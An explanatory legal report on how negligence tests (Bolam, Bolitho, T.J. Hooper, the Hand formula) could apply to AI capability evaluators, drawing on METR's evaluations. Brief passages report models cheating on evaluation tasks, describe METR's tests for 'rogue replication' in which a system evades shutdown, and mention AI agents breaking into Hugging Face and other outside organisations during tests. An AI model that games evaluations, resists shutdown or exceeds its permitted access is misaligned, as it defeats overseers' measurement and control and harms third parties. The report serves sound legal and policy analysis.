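# Negligence Standards for AI Capability Evaluators: Custom, Professional Opinion and Cost-Benefit Tests

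## What capability evaluators do and what a negligence claim must prove

A capability evaluator is a person or body that tests whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do specified dangerous things, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. Developers use the results to decide whether to release a model and how tightly to guard it. Under negligence law, a branch of civil law, people who injure others through carelessness must pay compensation. If an evaluator wrongly reports that a model lacks a dangerous ability, a judge or jury may have to decide whether the evaluator tested carefully enough, though nobody knows what a better test would have found. Courts have long decided similar questions about doctors, shipowners and accountants, but they have hardly any experience of doing so with AI, so lawyers have to argue largely by analogy.

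### One evaluation, from the question to the decision

In November 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model built for long programming tasks. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do without human help, tested it with OpenAI's cooperation and published a detailed account of the tests.

METR focused on two dangers, the first being an AI system that makes AI researchers more than ten times as fast. The second was what METR calls rogue replication, in which a system can acquire and keep the resources it needs to run while evading attempts to shut it down. Either could arise inside a company before any release, so METR asked both what this model could already do and how far OpenAI might get in the next six months. It did not look at biological weapons, persuasion or other misuse.

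Answering a question like that requires a threshold, the level of performance at which the answer changes. METR measures a model by its time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it would take a skilled human, that the model completes half the time. It judged that either danger would require a horizon of more than 20 hours. The whole conclusion depends on that figure, which is an expert judgment.

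METR's staff worked under a non-disclosure agreement and used the model through an API, which lets outsiders send a model instructions and receive its replies. They could also read the model's reasoning traces, the notes it writes while working out an answer. OpenAI assured METR that it had not artificially suppressed the relevant abilities, that it knew of no evidence directly contradicting METR's core results, and that it had shared any technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically. METR assumed these statements were true without verifying them.

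The next step was elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's full ability through prompts, tools, further training and repeated attempts. A missed capability, meaning a dangerous ability that the model has but the evaluation did not find, is most likely to occur at this step, because a model that fails a task may lack the ability or may only lack the right help. METR allowed the model 32 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per attempt, more than in any of its earlier evaluations, and found modest gains beyond 5 million. It also varied the scaffold, the software that lets a model run commands and keep track of a long job. The model did worse with OpenAI's Codex scaffold than with METR's, with an estimated horizon of less than an hour, though METR could not run the two on exactly the same tasks. METR acknowledged that another scaffold might do better but thought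 this was unlikely to change the conclusion.

To score the model, METR had it attempt 170 software tasks. METR had already estimated how long each task takes a human, mostly by having contractors do them. It fitted a logistic curve relating the chance of success to task length and estimated that the model had a 50% chance of completing a task of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. The estimate depended partly on METR's choices. METR counted runs in which the model cheated as failures; counting them as successes raised the estimate to 3 hours 50 minutes. Dropping seven tasks that its staff found faulty gave 3 hours 28 minutes. METR then projected past growth forward on aggressive assumptions and arrived at a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, under the 20-hour line.

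OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve METR's text. METR concluded that further development along the existing trend posed low risk from these two dangers, but it could not rule out a sudden break in the trend. OpenAI declared that the model does not reach the "High" level for AI self-improvement in its Preparedness Framework, the company policy that ties safeguards to measured abilities. METR's work was only part of the support for that decision. In the system card, the document that a developer publishes alongside a new model, OpenAI described five other tests under the same heading, and anyone who blamed METR for the decision would have to account for those tests too.

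The scoring choices that made little difference in 2025 had a large effect by the following summer. When METR (2026) tested a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had run on the same scaffold. Counting the cheating as failure gave a horizon of about 11.3 hours, and counting it as success gave more than 270 hours. Excluding those runs gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these figures robust. It still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rated the model below High on self-improvement. An evaluator can therefore report in good faith that a capability is absent when its main measurement is no longer reliable, and a court would have to decide whether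 care required more.

### Who does the testing and who pays

AI developers do most of the testing themselves. According to *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, internal teams typically first check whether a model crosses a capability threshold and, if it does, whether its safeguards are good enough. For example, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the company treated the model as able to help make known chemical and biological weapons but not novel ones, and released it with the expanded biological safeguards it had already applied to two earlier models. The developer pays for this testing and earns the revenue if the model goes on sale.

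Third-party evaluators, meaning those other than the developer, are funded in different ways. Irregular, an Israeli start-up with about 45 employees, has raised roughly $80 million from venture capital firms, according to The Indian Express. Its staff typically instruct a model to carry out a cyberattack inside a sealed environment and score how well it does. Sometimes they give it a task they know is impossible and score only its techniques. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that the organisation accepts no compensation for its evaluations, though companies including OpenAI and Anthropic give it access and tokens. Governments also run testing institutes at public expense, such as Britain's AI Security Institute.

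Outside evaluators, paid or unpaid, work on terms that the developer largely sets. For Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had API access for ten business days, used five tasks, and let Anthropic review and edit the summary. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal document, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR expects different terms in future. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR warned readers not to treat its evaluation as "robust formal oversight". If an evaluator is later accused of carelessness, ten days of access may justify a thin test, or it may be a reason the evaluator should have claimed less from the results.

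### The four elements, and where the standard of care fits

*Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) lists the elements of a negligence claim as duty, breach, causation and injury, which lawyers also call damage. Suppose a driver looks down at her phone, runs a red light and hits a cyclist, who breaks a leg. The driver owed a duty of care to other people on the road and breached it by running the light. The breach caused the harm, since the cyclist would otherwise have crossed safely, and anyone could have foreseen that kind of harm. The broken leg is the damage. The cyclist must prove all of this to the civil standard of more likely than not.

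A negligence claim fails if any one element is missing. If the junction is empty, the driver may get a traffic ticket, as Choi points out, but nobody has a negligence claim against her. If the cyclist slipped on ice and broke the leg before the driver arrived, the driver was just as careless but did not cause the injury.

The standard of care, the level of carefulness that the law requires, is used to decide breach, not whether the driver owed a duty or the cyclist was hurt. It is easy to apply to the driver because legislators have decided that drivers must stop at a red light. No comparable rule fixes how many tokens an evaluator should allow or how many scaffolds to try, and the Frontier Model Forum noted in 2025 that frontier capability evaluations lack technical standards. Choi, writing about people who build AI systems, expects that the law would not excuse ignorance of a commonly used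 technique, but also would not demand cutting-edge research that practitioners have yet to adopt. By analogy, an evaluator who ignored a widely used elicitation method would struggle to defend the omission, and one who missed a method published the month before probably would not. Most cases would fall between these two.

Three rival tests could settle those cases:

- Under the Bolam test, from English medical law, a professional is not negligent if a responsible body of fellow professionals would accept what she did, provided (this is the Bolitho qualification) that their opinion withstands logical analysis by the court.
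- Under the T.J. Hooper rule, from an American case about tugboats, custom, meaning what members of a trade ordinarily do, is evidence of reasonable care but does not settle the matter.
- Under the Hand formula, named after the American judge Learned Hand, leaving out a precaution is negligent when its burden B is less than the probability of harm P times the loss L, or B < PL.

Custom, professional opinion and cost-benefit tests are all ways to decide whether an evaluator breached its duty of care. A claimant who proves breach must still prove the other elements of negligence, which may be harder in cases about AI evaluations.

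### Why a missed capability usually leaves no record

A doctor who overlooks a tumour often finds out because it grows, but an ability that an evaluator overlooks in a model does not reveal itself in this way. It does no harm until somebody wants to misuse it, picks that model and finds prompts that work, which may never happen. Meanwhile the developer releases a successor, and once a newer model plainly has the ability, there is little reason to retest the old one.

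Harm may also come late, since the Frontier Model Forum warns that the most dangerous ways of attacking a system may be discovered only after release, when many different adversaries have had time to probe it. The harm may also be hard to trace. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a thief who uses an AI system to steal a woman's bank login. She may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which system. Even if investigators identified the model, they could not tell from the theft alone whether the evaluator missed an ability, whether the evaluator found it and the developer's safeguards failed, or whether the thief supplied most of the skill himself.

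What a court could do depends on how the truth comes out, if it does.

**The capability is never discovered.** The evaluator's file looks the same as that of an evaluator who was right. Like the driver at the empty junction, the evaluator may have been careless, but no one was injured, so there is no claim. Evaluators also learn nothing from the mistake.

**Other testers discover it later.** There is now a dated finding to compare with the original report, but there may still be no victim. The nearest recent example is METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). In November 2026 METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models of mid-July had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold at the time. The example is imperfect because "plausible" falls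 short of proof, and because the threshold concerns how far AI speeds up research at the company, which is broader than what a model can do in a test. METR also had far more information than most outside testers get, including a private version of Anthropic's report and extensive non-public data. Such differences in access will be common, so a later discovery may establish that the ability was there all along but leave open whether a careful tester with the earlier access would have found it.

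**It shows itself in harm.** van der Merwe and colleagues imagine a company that releases a model without carefully evaluating its potential for misuse. Within months a criminal uses it to build a computer worm that does millions of dollars of damage, which he could not have done without the model. Only in this situation can a claimant allege all four elements, and even then causation is open to attack, because the defendant can reply that further testing would have found nothing or that the developer would have released the model anyway. (The incidents of 2026 in which models broke into outside organisations during Irregular's tests raise a different problem, since there the testing itself did the damage.)

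### Whether any court has ruled

Two searches of news coverage on 4 December 2026 found no lawsuit against an AI evaluator and no ruling on a missed capability. The searches did not cover case-law databases, so they could have missed a case that received no press coverage.

The suits found for this report are against developers. In September 2026 a non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI after the company's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, an online library of AI models, during a test. The group wants a court order, according to ABC News' *AI safety group sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026), and OpenAI calls the suit meritless. On 12 November four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. Their complaint, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*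 (2026), seeks an injunction under a California statute on unfair business practices. The plaintiffs hope to stop the companies from developing AI models, according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*. Neither suit would require a judge to decide how carefully an outside evaluator must test.

A ruling may be a long way off. In 2024 van der Merwe and colleagues found little if any case law on the liability of even the companies that build general-purpose models. They add that a tort claim can take years or decades to reach final judgment and that most viable claims settle first. The first evaluator to face such a claim may well settle too, leaving the standard of care unchanged.

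## Deferring to professional opinion: the Bolam and Bolitho tests

With no ruling on a capability evaluator to go by, an English lawyer defending one would start from a case about a psychiatric patient.

### Bolam and Maynard

Mr Bolam was a voluntary patient at Friern Hospital, a mental hospital in London. He agreed to electroconvulsive therapy, in which doctors pass an electric current through the brain to cause a seizure. The staff did not give him a muscle relaxant or hold him down, and he thrashed so violently that he fractured his hip sockets. He sued the hospital's management committee for failing to give him the drug, restrain him or warn him of the risk.

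The case was tried in 1957 before Mr Justice McNair and a jury. Doctors disagreed about what the staff should have done. Many opposed relaxant drugs, and some thought holding a patient down could make fractures more likely. According to 12KBW (2017), a London barristers' chambers, even Bolam's own expert, who favoured anaesthetics, conceded that a large body of competent doctors took the opposite view and that he respected their opinion.

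McNair told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he has followed "a practice accepted as proper by a responsible body of medical men", merely because another body of doctors would have acted differently. But he added that a doctor may not "pig-headedly" carry on with an old technique once substantially the whole of informed medical opinion has rejected it, like a surgeon who does not believe in antiseptics. The jury found for the hospital. Judges still quote the direction, as in the High Court's *Brady v Southend University Hospital NHS Foundation Trust* (2020), a case about a misread scan.

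That left open what a judge should do when both sides call respectable experts and one side is more persuasive. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, answered this in Maynard v West Midlands Regional Health Authority (1984). Two consultants saw a patient with symptoms of tuberculosis and thought she might instead have Hodgkin's disease, a cancer. They operated to take a biopsy from her chest without waiting for the results of her sputum tests. The operation can damage a nerve even when the surgeon does it properly, and it left her with a paralysed vocal cord. She turned out to have only tuberculosis. The trial judge preferred the experts who criticised the decision to operate, but the appeal courts reversed him. Lord Scarman explained that a court may prefer one body of opinion to another, but cannot find negligence on that basis.

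On that reasoning, an evaluator would need to show that a responsible body of evaluators accepts her method, but not that most of her colleagues use it or that it is the best one.

### Bolitho: the doctor who did not attend

Patrick Bolitho was two years old when St Bartholomew's Hospital in London treated him for croup in January 1984. According to *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority 1997 (House of Lords)*, a case note from Hong Kong's PolyU, he went home after four days but returned the next day with more trouble breathing. The following afternoon he turned very white and wheezed badly. A senior nurse contacted Dr Janet Horn, the senior paediatric registrar, who did not come. Patrick recovered, then had a second episode and recovered again, but Dr Horn still did not come. About half an hour later his breathing and heart stopped. He suffered severe brain damage and later died.

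The health authority admitted that Dr Horn had breached her duty by not attending. Patrick's mother, who brought the claim, still had to prove that the breach caused the harm. She argued that a doctor at the bedside would have intubated Patrick (put a tube down his windpipe to keep it open). Dr Horn said that she would not have intubated him even if she had come, and the trial judge accepted this.

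If the inquiry had ended there, a doctor could escape liability by proving that she would have been careless a second time. English law does not allow that defence, as Solicitors Journal's *clinical negligence* notes in its account of a later case. A claimant can therefore win by proving either that the doctor would in fact have taken the step that was needed or that proper care required her to take it. Spencer (1998), in *Bolitho V. City and Hackney Health Authority*, called the latter "secondary negligence". The Bolam test came into an argument about causation because professional opinion bears on what Dr Horn ought to have done, though not on the factual question of what she would have done.

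Of the eight medical experts who gave evidence, five would have intubated Patrick after the second episode, if not the first, and three would not. The judge said that as a layman he would have sided with the five, but he could not call the other three unreasonable. The claim failed, and the House of Lords upheld the result in November 1997.

Lord Browne-Wilkinson tightened the Bolam test in his leading speech. The court must be satisfied that the opinion of the defendant's experts has a logical basis, not merely that they sincerely approve of what she did. Where the matter involves weighing risks against benefits, the court must also be satisfied that the experts "have directed their minds to the question of comparative risks and benefits" and reached a defensible conclusion. He expected judges to reject a competent expert's view very rarely. The three experts in Bolitho met this standard.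 Intubating a small child requires an anaesthetic and carries some risk of death, and Patrick had seemed well between episodes, which suggested only a small danger of total collapse.

The causation part of Bolitho could matter as much to an evaluator as the requirement of logic. An evaluator might admit that she should have tested a model with a web browser, but say that she would have tried the browser on a few tasks, seen nothing alarming and stopped. The court would then have to decide whether a responsible body of evaluators would also have stopped there. If so, her admitted breach would have made no difference.

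### People who read slides

Bolam and Maynard concerned what to do to a patient. Evaluators also interpret results, and their closest medical counterparts in that work are people who examine tissue under a microscope. In *Penney & Ors v East Kent Health Authority* (1999), a Court of Appeal case, three women sued over four cervical smears that screeners had reported as negative between 1989 and 1993. All three women developed cancer and had hysterectomies.

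The screeners examined six to eight slides an hour. If they had any doubt, they were supposed to pass the slide to a checker, who could pass it to a pathologist. Everyone agreed that even the best laboratories miss some cases, and national standards published in 1996 allowed for screeners missing 5 to 15% of abnormal smears. The judge had three questions to answer:

- What was there to see on the slide?
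- Could a screener taking reasonable care have failed to see it?
- Could a reasonably competent screener who saw it have treated the slide as negative?

The Court of Appeal held that the Bolam test does not apply to findings of fact, even when experts disagree about them. The judge therefore had to decide for himself what the slides showed, on the balance of probabilities. In a claim against an evaluator, a judge would decide in the same way whether the model had the dangerous ability at the time of the test, and could find that it did even if the evaluator's experts sincerely believed that it did not.

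Professional opinion counted in deciding whether the screeners had been careless, but the health authority's experts lost on that question as well. They had agreed with the other side that a screener should report a smear as negative only with "absolute confidence". One slide had four or five groups of abnormal cells, and no witness could explain how a screener of the time could have told whether they were harmless. The health authority's experts still thought the screener could reasonably have called the slide negative. The trial judge found this opinion illogical because it contradicted a standard the experts themselves accepted, and the Court of Appeal agreed that he was entitled to do so.

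The authority objected that cautious screeners would overwhelm the system with referrals. The court rejected this objection because a false negative can kill a patient, while a false alarm usually means a repeat smear and some anxiety. Dyer (1999), in *Health authority loses cervical smear appeal*, reported that the Department of Health had backed the appeal because it feared unattainable standards of accuracy. The judges tried to address that fear by limiting their decision to slides with obvious abnormalities. They added that a later cancer does not by itself prove a screener was negligent. Ireland's Supreme Court has since clarified the "absolute confidence" test, and a State Claims Agency spokesperson told the Medical Independent that the court had reaffirmed the ordinary Irish principles as the only test of professional negligence.

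Muller v King's College Hospital (2017) came closer to abandoning deference for this kind of work. A histopathologist examined a biopsy from a wound on a man's foot and diagnosed a harmless ulcer. Eight months later surgeons found a malignant melanoma, and experts who re-examined the original slides agreed that the signs were there. The hospital's expert thought a careful histopathologist could easily have made the mistake, and the hospital argued that his evidence was enough to clear her.

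Mr Justice Kerr disagreed. He reasoned that when doctors dispute a treatment, both sides may in a sense be right, because each may represent a respectable way of weighing risks and benefits. A pure diagnosis involves no such weighing, so two experts who disagree on whether the misreading was careless cannot both be right. He would have preferred to set the Bolam test aside, but Penney bound him to accept the defence expert's opinion unless it was indefensible. He found that it was, because, according to Exchange Chambers' *A review of recent clinical negligence cases*, the expert had applied the wrong legal test. The claimant gained little from the rejection of that opinion, because the judge also found that the cancer had probably spread before the first biopsy.

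The High Court drew the line more narrowly in Brady. Radiologists read two scans of a mass in Leia Brady's abdomen as showing dead fatty tissue. She said it was an infection and that the hospital should have taken a biopsy. The judge decided for himself what the scans showed, then assessed the radiologists' readings under Bolitho. He applied the ordinary Bolam test, with the Bolitho qualification, to the decisions about whether to suggest other diagnoses or order more tests. According to clinicalnegligence.blog's *Falling outside the principles of pure diagnosis cases* (2020), he found no negligence, although he also found that an earlier biopsy would have changed the outcome.

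Most complaints about a missed capability would resemble Brady more than Muller, because the claimant would usually argue that the evaluator should have run another test. English courts defer most to professional opinion on that question.

### How far anyone can re-read an AI test

In Penney and Muller, a second expert could examine the same slide under a microscope years later and see what the first had seen. An evaluator's nearest equivalent is the transcript, the record of what a model wrote and did during an attempt. If the evaluator has kept it, other experts can check whether she overlooked a success or misjudged a failure. METR's difficulty over how to count GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating was partly about how to judge what transcripts showed. A court could hear expert evidence on such questions, as it did about the cells on the slides.

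A transcript, however, records only what the model did with the help it was given. The screening report in Penney described the same weakness in smears. An abnormality may lie too high in the cervical canal for the usual instrument to reach, so re-reading the slide will not find it. Re-reading transcripts likewise will not reveal a capability that the evaluator never elicited. To find it, somebody would have to run the model again.

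Rerunning an evaluation is harder than re-examining the existing evidence. The developer controls the model and may have withdrawn it or changed the software around it. The new tester would need the same version with the same tools and safeguard settings. A model can also give different answers to the same prompt. One that succeeds at a task once in fifty attempts on average will fail all of its first twenty attempts about two times in three, so a success in the second run would not show that the original evaluator had been careless.

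Hindsight is a further problem. The judge in Penney had to ignore advances in screening made after the women's smears. A tester in 2028, using that year's elicitation methods, may prove that a 2026 model had the ability all along. To show that a careful evaluator would have found it in 2026, she would have to use only the methods, time and access available then.

Imperfect re-tests can still count as evidence. In Penney, one of the claimants' experts had screeners at his own laboratory examine the disputed slides. He admitted the exercise had several deficiencies, and the trial judge thought it of "fringe relevance", but the Court of Appeal held that it was admissible and that it gave the claimants some support. A laboratory in Birmingham had re-examined one slide and called it negative. The judge gave this result little weight because nobody could tell him how the re-examination had been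 done, and he suspected it was only a quick second look. By analogy, a court would probably admit a repeat of an AI evaluation but give it less weight for each difference from the original.

### Where courts stop deferring

British courts have almost entirely stopped applying the Bolam test to what doctors must tell patients about a treatment's risks and alternatives. In Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board (2015), an obstetrician had not told a diabetic woman of a 9 to 10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. They did, and her son was severely injured. The Supreme Court held that a doctor must take reasonable care to tell a patient about any material risk of a treatment and about reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably think it significant, whatever doctors usually disclose. Lady Hale, in a passage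 that 12KBW quotes, called the Bolam test "quite inapposite" where value judgments of this sort are involved.

McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board (2023) limited that change. A cardiologist did not offer a man an anti-inflammatory drug because she did not think he needed it, and he later died after a cardiac arrest. His family argued that she should have told him about the option. The Supreme Court held that whether an alternative is reasonable depends on professional opinion. It gave the example of a doctor who knows of ten possible treatments and, with responsible support, considers four of them reasonable. The doctor must discuss those four but need not mention the other six.

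Applied to evaluators, the two decisions suggest that a court would leave the choice of tests to professional opinion but might decide for itself what the evaluator had to disclose about the tests' limits. The analogy is loose because the duty in Montgomery rests on a patient's right to decide what happens to her own body, and a developer has no comparable interest in an evaluation. The developer has also usually set the limits itself, so it already knows them. Regulators and the public are more likely to need the warning, but the evaluator may owe them no duty.

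American courts have traditionally deferred to doctors differently, with most states measuring a doctor against the customary practice of the profession. A jury could not find that the custom itself was careless, whereas in ordinary trades, under the T.J. Hooper rule, custom is only evidence of reasonable care. Some states have moved away from this deference. In Helling v. Carey (1974), Washington's Supreme Court held two ophthalmologists liable for omitting a simple glaucoma test that their profession did not routinely give to patients under 40.

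In 2024 the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and lawyers, approved a restatement of malpractice law. Courts may choose to adopt its rules, which require the care, skill and knowledge that similar providers regard as competent. Under them, following custom remains strong evidence in a doctor's favour but no longer guarantees that she wins. An American evaluator who wanted the older protection would have to persuade a court to extend a privilege to an unlicensed occupation when courts have been cutting it back for doctors.

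It is uncertain whether an English court would treat an evaluator as a professional, since she needs no licence and answers to no professional body. In 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which the Ministry of Justice backs, published a relevant but non-binding legal statement on AI liability. According to a law firm's summary on Mondaq, the taskforce thinks ordinary negligence principles can deal with harm from AI. It says courts would ask whether a reasonable body of the profession would have acted as a professional defendant did, and that the answer will change over time. It expects courts to consider industry guidance, expert evidence and testing.

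The taskforce's examples mostly concern developers and professionals who use AI tools, such as radiologists. It thinks a developer of a general-purpose model is unlikely to owe a duty for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses. It says it is "not impossible" that a developer could be liable for creating a source of danger if it built a model without suitable safeguards, knowing that misuse could cause certain harms, but it expects such cases to be rare. An evaluation that reported the danger might give the developer that knowledge. If the evaluation wrongly reported no danger, it might help the developer's defence, and the injured person could then seek compensation from the evaluator instead.

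### The case for deferring to evaluators

Deference suits a field in which nobody can say what a better test would have found. Under the Hand formula, a judge needs at least a rough probability that more testing would have prevented the harm. Under Bolam, she asks whether competent evaluators at the time would have accepted this amount of testing, which witnesses can answer. The answer does not depend on what the model later did, so two evaluators who did the same work would get the same judgment even if only one of the models later caused harm. In Maynard the patient had no cancer, and in Brady the omitted biopsy would have found the infection, but neither fact settled whether the doctors had been careless.

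Deference also protects evaluators from hindsight in a field where methods change within months. Evidence of what peers knew and did at the time makes it harder to assume, after a newspaper has printed the prompt that made a model dangerous, that anyone would have tried it.

Another reason for deference is that few judges could say whether a model needs further training before a test of its hacking ability is informative. Lord Browne-Wilkinson thought that in medicine, too, a judge could not normally assess risks and benefits without expert evidence. A judge who chose between rival methods in a single trial might also discourage evaluators from using the rejected one.

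These arguments are weaker for evaluators than for doctors in one respect. Doctors see many of their patients again, and over the years the profession learns which practices harm people. Evaluators seldom find out when they have missed something, so they may agree that a test is adequate only because none of them has yet had reason to doubt it.

### Two evaluators who disagree about elicitation

Suppose Ana and Ben both test models for the ability to break into computer networks. Ana runs each task twenty times on a model, with a standard scaffold and a range of prompts. The model never succeeds, and she reports that it lacks the ability. Ben thinks such a test is worth little unless the evaluator has also trained the model on similar tasks, which takes a month and requires access that developers may refuse. A criminal later uses the model to break into a hospital's network, and Ben gives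 evidence against Ana.

Under Maynard, the judge could not find Ana negligent merely because he or she found Ben more convincing. An English court took the same approach to rival surgical techniques in a 2013 case about a knee operation. According to i-law's *Illustration of the application of the Bolam defence*, a responsible body of opinion supported each of the two methods, and the judge could not reject either as illogical. If Ana can call responsible evaluators who would have stopped where she did, she has the beginnings of a good defence.

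Her experts would still have to meet the Bolitho requirement by showing that they had weighed the cost of further elicitation against the danger of missing something. Measurements would help them do this. For instance, METR found that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gained only modestly from a larger token allowance, which is a reason a judge can follow for not spending more tokens. That finding is little evidence of whether further training would have helped, so Ana would need separate evidence on that. If her experts said only that developers do not allow further training, they would have explained why she did not do it, but not why she could safely report without it.

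The wording of Ana's report is her greatest legal risk. Her experts would probably agree that an evaluator should report that a model lacks an ability only when the tests justify saying so. Twenty failures without further training may not justify it, and her experts would then be contradicting a standard they accept, as the health authority's witnesses did in Penney. If Ana had written that the model failed twenty attempts per task without further training, she could have relied on the same evidence with much less risk.

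The comparison with Penney is limited because the balance of harms in that case was unusually clear. A doubtful smear led to another smear, whereas a doubtful evaluation may delay a product for weeks and cost its developer a great deal. Ana's experts could reasonably give some weight to that delay and cost, and a judge who accepted that they had done so honestly would find it hard to call their conclusion illogical.

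### A small field with the same clients

A more serious objection is that evaluators could protect one another. There are few of them, and they depend on the same few developers for access and in some cases for income. If an evaluator needs only a responsible body of supporters, she may always find one, because the people qualified to judge her face the same constraints and may have reason to defend them. English law does not require the body to be large. In De Freitas v O'Brien (1995), the Court of Appeal accepted about eleven specialist spinal surgeons, out of more than a thousand orthopaedic surgeons and neurosurgeons, as a responsible body.

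Bolitho gives a judge some protection against this, since she need not accept an opinion merely because of who holds it. In a 2017 judgment, available from the National Archives, the High Court said that even a highly eminent expert's opinion needs proper analysis before a court accepts it. The judges in Penney also quoted Lord Justice Bingham's earlier statement that a judge may take account of an expert's "demonstrated partisanship and lack of objectivity". A claimant's lawyer could therefore ask each defence witness who pays her organisation, which developers give it access and whether those developers can edit what it publishes.

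Commercial dependence does not make an opinion illogical, though. Suppose every evaluator tests for ten days because developers grant ten days, and over time they all come to believe ten days is enough. They may honestly believe this and defend it with sensible arguments about cost. A judge could reject their opinion only if she found a flaw in the reasoning, and the experts helping her look for one would come from the same small group. Evaluators also have no agreed standard for her to apply. The judge in Penney had an easier task because every expert accepted the absolute confidence standard, so the judge needed only to compare the defence opinion with it.

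Experts from outside the group, such as academics or security researchers with no developer clients, would give the claimant limited help. They could expose weak reasoning, and the judge could believe them on pure questions of fact. But their view on how much testing was enough would be only a second body of opinion, and under Maynard the judge may not find negligence just because she prefers it.

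## Treating custom as evidence but not as the answer: the T.J. Hooper rule

An English professional will usually defeat a negligence claim if responsible colleagues support what she did. Outside medicine, American courts do not let a trade protect its members in this way, and they cite *The T.J. Hooper*, a case about two tugboats without working radios.

### Two tugs and a weather forecast

In March 1928 the tugs T.J. Hooper and Montrose left Virginia for New York and New England, each pulling three barges of coal. The weather was fair. Around midnight on 8 March they passed the Delaware Breakwater, where they could have sheltered. The next day a gale caught them off Atlantic City. The last barge in each tow began to leak, and both sank on 10 March after the tugs had taken off their crews. The owners of the coal and of the barges blamed the tugs.

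The government's weather bureau broadcast forecasts from Arlington at ten in the morning and ten at night. The morning forecast on 8 March was for moderate winds, shifting to the east and southeast and increasing the next day. The evening forecast was for winds becoming "fresh to strong". Neither tug received the broadcasts. Both masters had brought their own radios, but the Hooper's was practically useless and the Montrose's was a home-made set in poor order.

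Four other tugs had left Virginia the same afternoon with three loaded barges each, and all four put in at the breakwater. In *The T.J. Hooper*, the trial judge, Coxe (1931), concluded from the testimony of three of their masters that they did so because of the radio reports. He found nothing in the sky or the barometer that should have worried the masters of the Hooper and the Montrose before they passed the breakwater. The negligence claim would therefore fail unless the tugs had a duty to carry working radios.

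No statute required the tugs to carry radios. Coxe based the duty mainly on what other tugs did. A captain called by the tugs' side testified that 90% of coastwise tugs had radios, and Coxe thought their use amounted "almost to a universal practice". The master of the Montrose admitted that he would certainly have sheltered if he had heard the forecasts. The master of the Hooper said he "quite likely" would have, but later tried to qualify his answer. Coxe held the tugs unseaworthy, meaning unfit for the voyage. The barges were unseaworthy too, so the barges' owner recovered only half its loss from the tugs.

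At the trial, then, custom helped the claimants, because the tugs had fallen short of it.

### What Learned Hand decided

The tugs' owner appealed to the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York. In *The T.J. Hooper*, Hand (1932) upheld the result but disagreed with Coxe about the custom. Coxe had counted all the radios on board, but Hand counted only those that owners supplied. He wrote that only one company equipped its tugs with radios and that the others relied on their crews to provide them, "so far as they can be said to have relied at all".

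Hand therefore had to decide whether an owner could escape liability because the business had not yet generally adopted radios. He accepted that reasonable prudence is usually what people commonly do. But "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and a trade may never set its own tests, however persuasive its habits are. Courts ultimately decide what care is required, and some precautions are so imperative that a defendant has no excuse for omitting them even if everyone else does.

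This passage made the case famous, though Hand hardly needed it. He also said there was no custom at all about radios, since some tugs had them and some did not. He reasoned that where some people have thought a device necessary, a court can at least say that they were right and the others "too slack".

Hand decided in *The T.J. Hooper* that following custom does not by itself rule out negligence, though lawyers often list the case among the tests of customary practice. In the dispute between Ana and Ben over whether an evaluator should train a model on similar tasks before testing it, Ana's responsible supporters are enough for her under Bolam, even if most evaluators go further. Under the T.J. Hooper rule, Ben's practice can count against her even if most evaluators do what she did.

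### What custom still proves

Custom is most useful as evidence of whether a precaution was practical. If several evaluators routinely train a model before testing it, Ana cannot easily argue that the step was impossible, unheard of or ruinously expensive. Hand made a similar point about radios, which cost little and worked reasonably well if maintained. The inference is weaker for evaluators because their access varies so much. A developer may let one evaluator train its model and refuse another, whereas a tug owner needed nobody's permission to install a radio.

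The date of the evidence also matters. Hand wrote in July 1932 that a suitable set "can now be got at small cost", although the tugs had sailed more than four years earlier. Coxe was more careful, finding that radio broadcasting was not new or untried in March 1928. The gap made little difference to Hand's conclusion about radios, but a gap of even one year could lead a court to find an AI evaluator negligent for omitting a method that had not yet been invented.

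An evaluator who falls below custom is harder to defend than one who merely meets it, because she has to explain why she left out a precaution her peers thought worth taking. She may have a good reason, such as having replaced the usual test with a more demanding one. If she doesn't, the claimant's evidence of custom already shows that the precaution was available and that competent people thought it worthwhile.

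If an evaluator followed the custom, the claimant has to show that the whole field was careless. American judges allow that finding but do not presume it. One federal appeals court, in a 1996 case that cites Hand, warned against finding without good reason that a whole trade had lagged. Another held in 2013 that even formal industry standards do not settle whether a defendant was negligent. An evaluator could therefore follow a published industry guide exactly and still lose, though the guide would be good evidence for her.

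### Was Hand right about the tugs?

Richard Epstein, an American legal scholar, thinks *The T. J. Hooper* rests on a mistake. In *The Path to the T. J. Hooper* (1992), he went back to the record, as the law professors William Landes and Richard Posner had done in a 1987 book. According to Hemel's *Tort Law as a Public Good* (2016), all three concluded that Hand had the facts wrong, because at least 90% of tugs on the East Coast had radios. Epstein also accused Hand of taking precedents out of context to write "a populist manifesto for the tort law".

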